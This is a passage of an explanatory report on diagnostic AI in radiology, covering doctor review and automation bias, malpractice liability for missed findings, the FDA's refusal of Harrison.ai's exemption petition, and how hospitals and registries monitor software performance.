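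Randomised trials that gave doctors a language model are more informative on this point, although the models were older. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three of them. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about treatment and care but took longer. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis whether doctors consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. In the last two trials, doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone.

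In these trials, adding AI improved doctors' performance more than adding a doctor's review improved the AI's. That supports part of the JAMA argument, but a failure to show that doctors add something is weaker than evidence that they do harm. The trials were also too small to provide much evidence about rare, dangerous errors, which are the main reason for the review.

In its next study, Microsoft plans to have patients at a Boston hospital talk to MAI-DxO and to compare the system's assessments with doctors' independent ones. If the doctors assess the same patients, researchers could count how many of the AI's mistakes the doctors also made, which is the number missing from the calculation above.

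### Losing the ability to check

Review could also become less effective if doctors who use AI every day get worse at working without it. The strongest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using AI for other patients. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, according to HMP Global Learning Network. That is a fall of six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

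Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance on AI was partly responsible. But the study was observational, and other things may have changed in the same months, such as the doctors' workload or which patients they examined without AI. By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a "reassuring signal" that doctors who use such software keep learning.

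The ACR defines a qualified end-user as somebody who could read the images without the AI. A radiologist might meet that definition when a hospital buys the software but lose the skill over the next five years without anybody noticing. The federal minimum number of mammograms physicians must read wouldn't reveal the loss, since they can read all of them with AI. Hospitals could detect it by having radiologists read a few scans each month with the software switched off, which might also help the radiologists keep the skill.

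### Making review work better

One remedy for automation bias is to have doctors record their own reading before they see the AI's. This gives the hospital an independent opinion and keeps the doctor in practice. It also shows whether the doctor changed the reading after seeing the AI's. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) uses seven sets of clinical data gathered this way to examine when doctors and AI together outperform either alone.

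Having doctors assess a case before they see the AI's opinion doesn't solve the problem completely. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* had already made their own estimates, and they still gave up 38 correct judgements. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists also read mammograms before seeing the AI's opinion. Sometimes they changed their rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, but when only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves. Reading first also takes longer, and it can't work fully with triage software, because when a scan has been moved up the queue, the radiologist already knows that the software found something.

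So far, explanations from the AI have not reliably helped doctors catch its mistakes. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when pictures showed the basis for the advice. In another study, written explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although some of the explanations contained errors.

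Agarwal and colleagues concluded from their chest X-ray experiment that, unless radiologists learn to use the AI's predictions better, most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist, and few to a radiologist using AI. A hospital could, for example, let software clear the scans it rates most likely to be normal and have radiologists read the rest without seeing its predictions. Radiologists would then spend no time approving easy results, and their readings would remain independent.

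The drawback is that when the software wrongly clears a sick patient's scan, no radiologist checks it. Removing normal scans also raises the share of the remaining scans that show cancer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that this may lead radiologists to unconsciously change how readily they call an image suspicious.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a compromise in which a doctor and the AI decide separately, and a second doctor reviews the case only if they disagree. But if the first doctor and the AI make the same mistake, the second doctor never sees the case. In the invented example, this would happen to between 15 and 60 of the 1,000 sick patients, depending on how much the first doctor's errors overlap with the AI's.

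For most tasks, having the doctor read the image first seems the safest of these designs while nobody knows how often the doctor and the software make the same mistakes. Dividing the cases between them makes more sense where the software has a very good record on normal images and radiologists are scarce.

### The trial that would settle it

To find out whether sign-off protects patients, researchers would need to compare the same AI with and without a doctor's review. They could randomly assign patients to AI alone, a doctor alone, AI with a doctor who sees its result from the start, or AI with a doctor who reads the case before seeing its result. They would follow the patients long enough to count missed disease and unnecessary treatment.

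A trial could reasonably start with normal chest X-rays. To protect patients in the AI-only group, a radiologist could read their X-rays a few days later, after the researchers had recorded the AI's result. This delayed reading would suit conditions in which a short wait does little harm, but not a clot in the lungs. It would also let an American hospital keep a doctor's signature on every final report.

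The trial would have to be large. In the invented example, AI alone misses 10% of cases and review may reduce that to 6%. Reliably detecting that difference would take more than 700 patients with the disease in each group. If one X-ray in 100 showed the disease, each group would need over 70,000 X-rays. MASAI had about 53,000 women in each group. The trial should also run for at least two years, because radiologists in the clot study rejected far fewer of the software's findings in the second year than at the start. A trial lasting a few months would test reviewers who were still getting used to the software.

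## Who is liable when diagnostic AI is wrong?

Nobody has run such a trial, so courts will have to decide who pays for a missed diagnosis without knowing how often a doctor's review would have caught it. They will mostly apply law that predates diagnostic AI. An injured American patient can bring a claim against the doctor, the hospital or the company that made the software.

### Claims against doctors, hospitals and companies

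In a malpractice claim, the patient must prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and caused the injury by doing so. Courts generally judge doctors by what other specialists would have done, according to *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024). Missing a finding isn't automatically negligent, because careful radiologists miss things too.

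A hospital is normally liable for the negligence of its employees, though many radiologists are contractors. It can also be negligent itself, for example by installing software without testing it. Mello and Guha describe a case in which patients accused an Atlanta hospital of failing to update the software on a surgical microscope.

Product liability covers defects in a product's design, manufacture, or warnings. Most states require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design existed and that the injury was foreseeable. The patient has to explain how and why the software made an error, not just show that it did, which is hard when even the developer may not know how the model reached its output. Courts have also hesitated to apply product liability to software because it isn't a tangible object.

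Companies sometimes have another defence, preemption, under which federal law blocks certain state claims over devices the FDA has reviewed. It mainly protects makers of devices that went through premarket approval. In 1996 the Supreme Court allowed claims over a device with 510(k) clearance to go ahead. Almost all AI devices have that kind of clearance, so preemption would probably protect few of their makers.

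### One missed bleed, four versions

This case is adapted from one that researchers have put to mock jurors. A man of 50 arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms, and his doctors suspect a stroke. If a clot caused it, the drug t-PA may dissolve the clot, but t-PA can also make bleeding much worse. A radiologist reads a CT scan of his head and reports no bleeding. But there is a bleed, and after the doctors give him t-PA, he suffers permanent brain damage.

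If the hospital used no AI, this is an ordinary malpractice case. The patient's expert says a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed, and the radiologist's expert says it was too faint. The patient might also argue that the hospital should have had AI. Mello and Guha think courts could eventually see a failure to adopt such tools as harmful. The AMA's policy is that doctors should not face penalties for working without AI while standards are still changing.

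Now suppose the AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist dismissed the alert. The legal test is the same, but the patient's lawyer can show the jury that the software found what she missed. Her best defence is that she looked at the flagged area, had a reason for disagreeing, and knew the software often raised false alarms. This will be easier to prove if she recorded her reason at the time, as the FSMB expects.

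In the third version, the software also found no bleed, and the radiologist agreed with it. She can't defend herself just by pointing to the software, because the FDA allows such products on the assumption that she reads the scan herself. The patient could also sue the company, but the software is labeled as missing one bleed in 20, so it may have worked as designed. The claim would be stronger if the company knew the software did badly on scans from one type of machine and hadn't warned anyone.

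The last version, in which no doctor reviewed the scan, is hypothetical in the United States. With no radiologist to sue, the patient could sue the company, the hospital that chose to use the software this way, and perhaps the doctor who gave the t-PA. But a court might decide that the company isn't a healthcare provider and can't commit malpractice, and the patient might be unable to prove a design defect. His claim could be weaker than if a careless radiologist had signed the report. That is a good reason to settle liability before removing the doctor. Some of the licensing proposals would shift liability towards the developer as the software becomes more independent.

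### What mock jurors decide

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested the first three versions in a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed lung cancer that led to the patient's death. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives most of the results for the brain bleed:

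| Version of the case | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Radiologist missed the bleed, no AI | About 56% |
| Radiologist and AI both missed it | 50% |
| Both missed it, and participants knew how often the AI's negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| Radiologist missed it, AI found it | 73% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 78.7% sided with the patient in the lung cancer case when the AI had found the cancer.

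The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, yet participants judged her much more harshly when the AI had been right. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI is always right. Participants were more lenient when they learned the AI's error rate, even when it had disagreed with the radiologist. A hospital that monitors its software could use its own error rates to defend a radiologist, although they could hurt her case if they showed that the software was rarely wrong.

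The gap between 56% and 50% is small and may be due to chance, so the study provides little evidence that agreeing with a wrong AI protects a radiologist.

The team's next experiment tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects how often people side with the patient. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, reports that 282 participants read one of two versions of the stroke case above, in which the AI correctly flagged the scan. 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 52.9% when she had read it once without the AI and again with it.

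Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result is also one of the better remedies for automation bias, so the legal incentive and patient safety both favor it. Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, that reading twice takes longer but should reduce liability when the radiologist misses something. A hospital would need to save the first reading to prove it happened.

Other research concerns treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice and harmed a patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. In their scenario, an AI recommends either the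 standard or an unusual dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer.

Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. When the AI recommended the standard dose, the Americans gave a doctor who accepted the advice an average of 5.45 and one who rejected it 4.74. When it recommended an unusual dose, they rated accepting and rejecting the advice about equally reasonable.

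Tacconelli and colleagues included German doctors because German courts usually rely on an independent medical expert, whereas an American jury chooses between experts hired by each side. The German doctors were more lenient overall, but they also rated a doctor who rejected standard advice lower (5.31) than one who accepted it (6.03). So the preference for following AI extends to people with medical training.

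Participants in all these experiments read a short account instead of hearing days of expert testimony, as jurors might in a trial. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but lawyers settle claims partly by guessing what a jury would do, so jurors' attitudes can affect settlements too.

### How liability could make doctors defer

A radiologist who knows about these results has a reason to accept the AI's alerts even when she thinks they are wrong. Suppose the software flags bleeding in 20 stroke patients, and she is 95% sure that each alert is false. If she rejects all 20, she will probably miss about one bleed and may face a lawsuit she is likely to lose. If she accepts them all, she avoids that lawsuit, but about 19 patients may get t-PA late or not at all.

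Those patients could sue as well, though she could point out that the AI had agreed with her. Both of Bernstein's cases involved a missed abnormality, so they don't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who accepted a false alarm.

For less urgent conditions, the likely result is more tests. Bernstein worries about "defensive medicine", in which doctors order extra scans mainly to protect themselves. These scans cost money and make patients anxious, and some lead to further procedures.

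There is little evidence on whether this is already happening. Radiologists in the clot-detection study accepted more alerts over time, but that may have had nothing to do with fear of lawsuits.

### What courts have decided

Very few court cases address liability for diagnostic AI. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from software, including cases outside healthcare. Few of them involved AI. But courts did not seem to distinguish AI from older software, so rulings about older software may shape later AI cases.

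The most relevant decision is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, from Alabama in 2023. A clinic used a program to screen a young man with a family history of congenital heart defects. The program rated him "normal", and he died weeks later. The court allowed a trial on the claim that the doctors should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the software licence left final decisions to the doctors and partly because the developer was not a "healthcare provider" under state law.

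This gives companies a good reason to write a doctor's review into their contracts. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, a law firm note, advises making clear in marketing and training that AI doesn't replace a doctor's independent judgement. The FDA's clearance process already encourages similar wording. A company that sells its software as finding what doctors miss can therefore still argue in its defence that the doctor was responsible for a missed finding.

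Developers don't always escape liability. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court upheld a claim that a hospital drug-ordering program had a defective interface, which led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. The patient's side could point to a specific flaw on the screen, but it would be much harder to identify the flaw in a neural network that missed a faint bleed.

Newer cases may test who is liable when there is no doctor to blame. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He alleges that ChatGPT delayed treatment for a blood clot in his lungs by discouraging him from seeking urgent care, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026). The case involves a consumer chatbot that no hospital had chosen or tested, so a ruling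 might have little bearing on software that reads scans.

Experts disagree about where the courts are heading. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, says courts are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI does (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the *Nature Health* study, told AJMC that he expects software companies to be better able to protect themselves. Hilbert was talking about AI in general and Sheppard about medicine, so both could be right.

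No American court appears to have decided a malpractice case about a radiologist who followed or overruled modern diagnostic AI. Some disputes may have ended in private settlements, which leave no precedent.

### Where the professional bodies put the burden

In its 2026 practice parameter, the ACR states that practices and their physicians "ultimately bear responsibility and liability" for the care those physicians provide. It asks manufacturers to document their products and to tell customers before releasing a new version, but does not address manufacturers' liability. The ACR can't decide who is liable, and it cautions against using the parameter in malpractice cases, but a manufacturer's lawyer could still quote its statement about physicians' liability in the company's defense.

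The FSMB takes a similar view of the doctor's duty, even when the hospital supplied the AI, according to a news article excerpted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

The AMA places more of the burden on companies. Its policy, as Tyroch reprinted it in March 2026, is based on the principle that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know the risks and prevent the harm. For autonomous AI used in screening, diagnosis or treatment, the AMA says this is the developer, who "must accept this liability" for system failures and misdiagnoses. It also says developers should carry suitable insurance and accept the liability in their contracts with users.

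The policy also covers AI that works with a doctor. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a product and this prevents them from reducing the risk, the hospital or insurer should be liable. Doctors should not be liable for a product's performance if they had no reason to know of problems with its quality or safety. If a contract has a "gag clause" that forbids users from disclosing faults or injuries, the party that imposed or enforced the clause should be liable for any harm.

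In October 2026 the AMA published a fuller framework that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which determine who covers the cost of a claim. In November the AMA went further, calling for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants the law to require AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations.

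This would protect radiologists less than it seems to. Most radiology AI is intended to assist a doctor who also interprets the image, so a radiologist who accepted a "no bleed" result without looking at the scan would not have used the product as intended. One who looked carefully and missed a very faint bleed might not have been negligent anyway. The proposal would matter more where doctors can't check what the AI did, as in Bettelheim's example of an AI that bases its advice on incomplete laboratory results.

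European radiologists were split on the question. In a survey by the European Society of Radiology, cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected radiologists to take legal responsibility when an AI system causes harm, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### Is the doctor taking the blame for someone else's system?

A radiologist often doesn't choose the software, can't see how it works, and has no control over its updates or the number of scans waiting for her. But if she signs the report, she may be the easiest person to sue. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim wrote in 2025 that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology. They noted that people consistently considered doctors more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

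The objection is strongest when the doctor had no chance to catch the error. Suppose triage software fails to flag the man's bleed, and his scan waits three hours behind less urgent ones. The radiologist finds the bleed as soon as she opens the scan, but by then he has suffered brain damage. She made no error, so the fault lies with the software, or with a hospital that let it set the order of the queue without checking how often it missed bleeds.

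It is weaker when the bleed is visible on the image. The radiologist is then well placed to prevent the harm, since reading the image is her job and doesn't require understanding the software. If she could escape liability by blaming the AI, she would have less reason to look carefully, and the hospital would have less reason to give her time to do so. By the AMA's own principle, she should carry some of the responsibility.

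However, liability encourages careful review only if courts reward care. In Bernstein's first experiment, participants were much harsher on a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had caught than on one who missed it when the AI did too, even though the first may have studied the scan just as carefully. Such judgments encourage radiologists to agree with the AI more than to review scans carefully. The second experiment is more hopeful because participants were more lenient when they learned that the radiologist had read the scan independently.

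It would be fairer to hold the radiologist liable for what a careful reader would have seen, the hospital for how it tested the software and staffed the department, and the company for faults in the product. Mello and Guha suggest that contracts could divide some of this liability. A developer could agree to pay for errors in the software's output while the hospital pays for misuse or poor installation. In 2024 they thought hospitals could bargain for such terms because many developers were competing for their business. A large hospital system may be able to get these terms, but a small radiology practice probably can't. A contract also won't help a patient who has to prove a claim before anyone pays.

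### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue software companies. It came into force in December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products placed on the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so a hospital could have AI tools under both sets of rules for some years.

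The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. Many American claims have failed because patients can't see inside the software, a problem these rules address.

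The HeartWise licence would also be less useful in Europe. A company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured patient, and that liability doesn't shrink because a doctor also made a mistake. In the version of the stroke case where the software and the radiologist both missed the bleed, the patient could claim full compensation from the company if the software was defective. The company might then seek a contribution from the radiologist or the hospital under national law.

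The patient would still have to show that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Missing one bleed doesn't necessarily make a product defective if it usually finds them. The directive should help more when the software has a systematic fault, such as missing small bleeds after an update, because a company remains responsible for defects in updates under its control.

Each country's own law still governs claims against doctors and hospitals. The European Commission had also proposed a directive on fault-based claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The liability of a German radiologist who overruled a correct AI alert would therefore still depend on what a court's medical expert considered reasonable.

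## Should AI be checked before sale or where it is used?

Somebody has to check that diagnostic software works before it is used, because a lawsuit over a missed bleed comes too late to help the patient. The FDA checks most products before they go on sale, and the American College of Radiology (ACR) wants each practice to check them again on its own patients. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes AI for X-rays and CT scans, asked the FDA to drop its check for some products in return for closer monitoring after sale. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026.

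### What Harrison.ai wanted

A company that sells software for detecting collapsed lungs normally needs a new 510(k) clearance from the FDA to sell software for detecting rib fractures. Harrison.ai wanted an exemption for companies that already had one clearance for a similar product. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) covers software for detection (CADe), diagnosis (CADx), both together, and triage (CADt). A triage clearance would have exempted only a company's later triage software, while a clearance for any of the other kinds would have exempted later software of all four kinds. A company with a cleared chest X-ray detector could therefore have started selling software that scores breast lumps for cancer without first showing the FDA its evidence.

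In return, according to the American College of Radiology's (ACR, 2026) comments to the FDA, companies would have had to monitor their products after sale, let hospitals export the AI's results, and put the instructions inside the software. They would have been allowed to sell exempt products only to sites that trained their users, and the main users would have had to be able to interpret the images without the AI. The ACR defines a qualified end-user in almost the same way, so Harrison.ai was offering radiologists something they had long asked for.

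By law, a petition of this kind succeeds automatically if the FDA doesn't respond within 180 days. The FDA refused the petition less than three weeks before that deadline.

### The case for fewer reviews

Harrison.ai argued that American patients were missing out on software that doctors elsewhere already used. Radiologists check a chest X-ray for any abnormality, and in other countries companies sell AI that checks for more than 100 findings at once. In the United States, companies usually seek clearance for a few findings at a time. Harrison.ai received its first American clearance in 2022 and had nine, covering 13 findings, when it published *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, its reply to the refusal. At that pace, clearing 100 findings would take about 30 years.

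The company expects the delay to hurt rural patients most, because they may wait a long time at night for a radiologist to read their X-rays. It cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the country. Cook of the ACR writes that nearly 90% of surveyed members use some form of AI. Both figures could be right if most radiologists use AI for only one or two tasks.

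Other companies made a similar case. Lunit told the FDA that requiring an experienced manufacturer to file a new 510(k) for every minor update or new type of lesion adds little safety and a lot of cost, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. Harrison.ai also wanted more freedom in how it tested its products so that it could study many findings together, which would be closer to how radiologists work.

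This is persuasive when a company adds a closely related finding to a product it has sold for years, but much less so for the breast software in the example above, where experience with chest X-rays would help little. The exemption would also have favoured established companies, since a newcomer would still have needed a full review for its first product. But RevealDx, which had already received a clearance that February, opposed the petition because nobody had shown that monitoring after sale worked well for these products.

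### What the radiology societies said

The ACR listed ten recommendations in case the FDA granted the petition, but did not ask the FDA to reject it. Several of the recommendations would have narrowed the exemption considerably. The earlier clearance would have to be for the same type of device, a similar technology and a related kind of image. Experience with chest CT could count towards abdominal CT, for example, but experience with flat chest X-rays could not count towards CT. The ACR warned that otherwise a company might get a simple product cleared just to qualify for the exemption on a harder one.

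The FDA publishes a summary of each product it clears, which is most buyers' main source of information about the product. These summaries would end if the review did, so the ACR recommended that companies publish an equivalent, along with their monitoring plans and results, and give the FDA a confidential file of their evidence. It also recommended random audits and a commitment from the FDA to reconsider the exemption periodically.

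The most demanding recommendation was that companies sell exempt products only to sites that had agreed by contract to take part in a national registry. The ACR gave its own registry, Assess-AI, which charges fees, as an example. The requirement would have improved monitoring but also brought customers to the ACR.

In a surprising concession, the ACR suggested that if every user could read the images unaided, the FDA might be able to rely on tests of the software alone, without studies of how doctors perform with it. But in the experiments on automation bias, even very experienced radiologists often went along with wrong suggestions, so those studies are probably still needed.

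The RSNA (2026) opposed the petition outright. It pointed out that radiology AI can fail silently, for instance by missing a finding, whereas a broken scanner is usually obvious. It also saw no evidence that a company's success with one product predicts success with the next. But the RSNA agreed with Harrison.ai that the current rules suit AI poorly. Many products have to stay "locked" after clearance, so a company can't easily adjust them when scanners and patients change.

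Most of the 48 comments the FDA received opposed the exemption. The opponents included a patients' group and the Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations.

### The 2021 proposal

Radiologists had fought off a broader exemption five years earlier. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA temporarily relaxed some of its rules. For example, it let hospitals use modified X-ray machines without further review. On 15 January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the federal health department proposed making many of these changes permanent. It also proposed ending 510(k) review for whole classes of products, including AI and computer-aided detection software. The ACR, the RSNA and SIIM objected.

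The Biden administration withdrew the plan that April, saying that the department had published it "without adequate scientific support", as AuntMinnie reported. The administration found no evidence that the department had consulted the FDA. The notice also contained mismatched product codes and descriptions.

The proposal had treated a product as safe if MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device problems, contained few reports about it. This is a poor test for radiology AI because, as the ACR explained in its 2026 comments, radiologists who disagree with the software rarely file a report. They write their own conclusion and move on to the next scan, so a product could make errors every day and have no reports in MAUDE.

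According to Carey in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, Harrison.ai presented its petition as building on a solution from the first Trump administration. The company had learned from the earlier failure, because its version kept the review of a company's first product and added monitoring.

### Why the FDA refused

The FDA can exempt a moderate-risk device from 510(k) review only if it finds that the review isn't necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency concluded that the law did not allow the exemption and that it would be against the public interest.

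One objection was that a clearance applies to a product and doesn't certify the company's methods. Over several years, the FDA had put every 510(k) application for one type of CAD software on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the company's testing or the results. Many of the applicants already had a CAD product on the market (Carey).

Harrison.ai sees the same statistic as a sign that the FDA should review its standards. If every applicant fails at first, including experienced ones, the FDA may be asking for the wrong thing or explaining it badly. That is possible, but a hold only pauses an application, and the figure covers one product type. Deciding between the two readings would require knowing how often a hold led a company to fix a real fault. The statistic still weakens the case for the petition, because under the exemption the FDA would not have seen those tests before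 the products went on sale.

The FDA also objected that companies would assess their own products' risks and choose their own monitoring plans, and that the petition gave the agency no way to evaluate those plans.

### Would a radiologist notice a fault?

When the FDA considers an exemption, it asks whether users would readily detect a change that made the device less safe, before it caused harm. Harrison.ai argued that they would, because licensed radiologists look at the images themselves and sites test routinely.

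The FDA rejected this, replying that for an individual patient, nobody may know whether the radiologist and the software are right until after a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, a doctor often can't tell without a biopsy whether the AI has marked a cancer or a harmless spot.

This was the most important part of the decision, and it is hard to reconcile with the FDA's usual approach. The agency clears detection software on the understanding that a doctor reviews every image. If doctors can't be relied on to notice faults, that review protects patients less than it seems to.

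The two positions are partly compatible. A radiologist may correct the software on one scan without knowing that it now misses 20% of bleeds instead of 10%, because noticing that change requires counting the misses. But the FDA's reasoning also applies to single scans, where it conflicts with the five radiology societies' 2024 statement that the radiologist typically spots a failure before the report is final.

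### Agreeing changes in advance

The FDA suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans instead. In such a plan, a company tells the FDA before clearance how it intends to change the product later and how it will test each change. A company might plan to retrain its fracture detector on images from a new brand of scanner and promise to release the new version only if it finds at least as many fractures as the old one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make that change without applying again.

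The FDA still checks AI before it is sold, but it can review a company's plan for a series of updates once instead of reviewing each update. The RSNA wants these plans to be compulsory, with a way for radiologists to report problems directly to the FDA and not only to the company. It also wants long-term access to older versions, so that a hospital can find out whether an update caused a problem.

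Harrison.ai says the plans don't solve its main problem, the cost of getting a product with many findings cleared. It now wants the FDA to accept tests of the software alone in place of reader studies, give more weight to data from other countries, and count time saved as a benefit. It also wants the FDA to record how often companies remove findings from a product in response to the agency's feedback. That record would be useful whoever is right, because nobody can now tell how many of those findings worked badly and how many were just expensive to test.

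DeepHealth's foundation-model software still got through the ordinary 510(k) route that September, according to Imaging Technology News.

### How a hospital checks for itself

Even a thorough FDA review can't show how software will perform on a particular hospital's scanners. The American College of Radiology (2025) told the FDA that some institutions test this themselves over about three to six months. They first run the software on past scans with known diagnoses, away from patient care. If it does well, a few doctors try it on current patients before everyone gets it. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) recommends a similar sequence and adds a step in which the hospital asks whether the tool is worth having.

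The checking has to continue because of drift, the change in performance that can follow a new scanner or a different mix of patients. A more mundane failure can occur when a technologist renames a type of scan. The system may stop sending those scans to the AI, and nobody gets an alert because the AI never received them.

When an AI tool's performance falls, the ACR advises hospitals to tell the vendor, look for the cause, and if necessary go back to an earlier version or switch the tool off. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, also gives hospitals monitoring duties separate from the vendor's.

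### How Assess-AI works

Few hospitals have time to compare thousands of AI results with radiologists' reports by hand. The ACR's Assess-AI registry automates the comparison. Each hospital removes identifying details from its data, then sends the registry the AI's result, the text of the radiologist's report, and information about the patient and the scanner. The images stay at the hospital.

Reports are free text, so a large language model reads each one and answers a simple question, such as whether the radiologist reported bleeding in the brain. The registry compares the answer with the AI's result and shows the hospital how often the two agree, next to figures for similar hospitals and the whole country. In May 2026 the registry covered at least a dozen findings, including brain bleeds, clots in the lungs and neck fractures (American College of Radiology).

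The American College of Radiology (ACR) calls the language model's answers "surrogate ground truth". Its *Assess-AI FAQs* acknowledges that such models can make things up, so the ACR tests and monitors them. But even if a model read the report perfectly, the registry would still have only the radiologist's opinion.

### When both are wrong

If the software and the radiologist both miss a bleed, the registry records an agreement. The ACR wants experts to review cases where the two disagree, so the experts won't look at mistakes that both make.

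The effect on the figures can be large. In the earlier invented example, 1,000 patients had a tumour, the software missed 100 of them and the radiologist missed 150. In the worse version, both missed the same 60 patients. The reports would then mention a tumour in 850 patients, and the software would have found 810 of those. A hospital that treated the reports as the truth would calculate a sensitivity of 95%, when the real figure was 90%. It would also count as false alarms the 90 tumours that the software found and the radiologist missed. If the software's mistakes were unrelated to the radiologist's, the hospital would calculate the correct sensitivity of 90%.

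Comparing the AI's results with radiologists' reports is less reliable if the radiologists see the AI's results before writing the reports, as often happens. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, a study of 650 scans at an American hospital group, the radiologists who wrote the comparison reports had full access to the AI's output. If radiologists begin to trust the software too much, they agree with it more often and it appears to improve.

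A British teleradiology company used a better method to audit its software for brain bleeds. According to *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, 30 radiologists re-read scans before seeing the original report or the AI's result. This method can catch mistakes that the software and the original radiologist both made, but it takes a lot of work. If one scan in 100 shows the disease and the software and radiologist both miss the same 6% of those cases, an auditor would have to re-read about 1,700 random scans to find one shared miss.

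Some outputs can't be checked against a report. A radiologist can't confirm a risk score by looking at the image, so the hospital has to follow patients for years to see who becomes ill.

### How many scans does it take?

Even with perfect knowledge of who is ill, a hospital needs a lot of scans to notice that its software has got worse. Suppose the software used to find 90% of cases and now finds 80%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of patients with the disease that it needs is:

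n = [1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)]² ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 69

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the share of positive scans the software finds. Among 69 patients with positive scans, the software should find about 62, and after the fall it would find about 55. If one scan in 100 is positive, the hospital needs about 6,900 scans to collect 69 positive ones.

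The table compares an invented small practice, which runs the software on 2,000 scans a year, with a registry that pools 200 such practices.

| Change in the software | Scans needed | Small practice | Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 80% of disease instead of 90% | 6,900 | About 3½ years | About 6 days |
| Finds 85% of disease instead of 90% | 25,300 | Nearly 13 years | About 3 weeks |
| Correctly clears 80% of healthy patients instead of 90% | 70 | About 2 weeks | Under 2 hours |

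A small practice would notice extra false alarms quickly, because nearly all its patients are healthy. It would take years to notice extra missed cases, which are usually more dangerous, and by then it would probably have replaced the software or the scanner.

The registry is much faster, but only if the fault affects every practice. If one practice out of 200 has the problem, the national figure falls from 90% to 89.95%, and nobody would notice. Grouping practices that share a scanner or a software version would help, and the registry collects both details. A fault on a scanner that 20 of the practices use would take about two months to detect. But the more groups the registry checks, the more false alarms it gets. Testing all 200 practices separately would wrongly flag about ten of them each time.

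### Gaps in the evidence before sale

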